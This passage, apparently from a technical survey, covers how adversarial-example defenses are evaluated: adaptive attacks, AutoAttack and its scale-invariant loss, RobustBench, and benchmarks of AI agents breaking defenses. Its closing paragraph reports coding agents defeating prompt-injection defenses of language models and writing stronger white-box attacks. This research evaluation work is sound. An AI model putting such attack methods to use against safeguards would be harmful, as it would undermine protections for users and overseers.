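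Carlini and colleagues warn that passing their checklist does not prove a defense works. A useless defense could pass every item, and some of the strongest defenses of the time, including the networks from Mądry's group, did not satisfy the whole list. They also estimate that only one paper re-examined earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

The advice to use adaptive attacks caught on, but using them well proved difficult. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences. Their designers had all tried adaptive attacks, but all thirteen defenses still failed. The researchers looked for possible weaknesses in each defense by reading its paper and then its code. According to the paper, no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and other versions of the underlying ideas might still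 improve robustness.

Most of the checks in the guidelines detect symptoms of a bad evaluation. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct check. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the attack is too weak to find one. The proposed check sets up a case where an adversarial example certainly exists, so an attack that misses it must be too weak.

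### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two researchers may attack the same defense with different success. AutoAttack offers a fixed minimum that is the same for every defense. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that shortens its steps automatically when progress stalls
- the same method aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes
- an attack that searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary
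- a random search that changes square patches and uses no gradients

Under this all-or-nothing score, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all four attacks. Trying nine targets in turn also makes the attack effectively untargeted, because reaching any one of them counts as success.

AutoAttack also addresses a weakness in the usual classification loss. A network that multiplies all its logits by ten keeps the same class boundaries but becomes far more confident, and the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes. AutoAttack's second loss divides by a difference between logits to cancel the scale. In its simplest form, with ℓ_y as the logit of the true class and ℓ₍₁₎ and ℓ₍₃₎ as the largest and third-largest logits, it is

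$$L_{DLR}(x,y)=-\,\frac{\ell_y-\max_{i\neq y}\ell_i}{\ell_{(1)}-\ell_{(3)}}$$

Suppose the logits are 10 for the true class and 7 and 2 for the next two classes. The loss is −3/8, and it stays −3/8 if the logits become 100, 70 and 20. The same change reduces the probability of the second class, which drives the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss, from about 5% to less than one in a trillion.

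RobustBench applies AutoAttack to networks that researchers submit. Its main ImageNet test uses 5,000 validation images and a budget of 4/255, and by 2024 the leading networks kept nearly 60% accuracy. The ranking excludes defenses that make random choices, have no useful gradient or run an optimization for each image, because a fixed set of attacks can easily overestimate their robustness. For example, a random transformation defense from Sitawarin's group did well under AutoAttack but failed under an attack designed for it. These rules would exclude random resizing and JPEG compression.

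Even for ordinary networks, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and designers may gradually adapt their defenses to it. RobustBench therefore also accepts lower accuracy figures from outside researchers who find a better attack.

### AI agents as attackers

Because expert attacks take a lot of labor, researchers have tested whether AI agents can do the work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched 612,495 papers for image defenses with public code and got 51 implementations running. They added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit (8/255 for ImageNet), and must return altered images. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy, so a defense that counts as broken may still have some robustness.

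Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at first the best single model, broke 11 of the 51 real defenses and 13 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. Research code is messy, and most of the difficulty came before the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the real defenses to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and successfully attacked 13 with FGSM and 11 with PGD.

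Masked gradients hindered the agents, as they had human researchers. In one case the model replaced a step that had no gradient with the sum of the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction. The model never found a fix for gradients that existed but pointed the wrong way. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Many early ImageNet defenses date from the years when researchers used that version.

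A few months later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and 79% of the exercises. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. These results come from models available in 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

More recent work uses agents to attack defenses for language models. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of three defenses against prompt injection and raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. In prompt injection, text from an outside source hijacks a model. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents wrote new white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten prompt injection defenses. Five had almost completely stopped a fixed set of handwritten attacks,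 but automated attacks that adapted to each defense got through four of those five.
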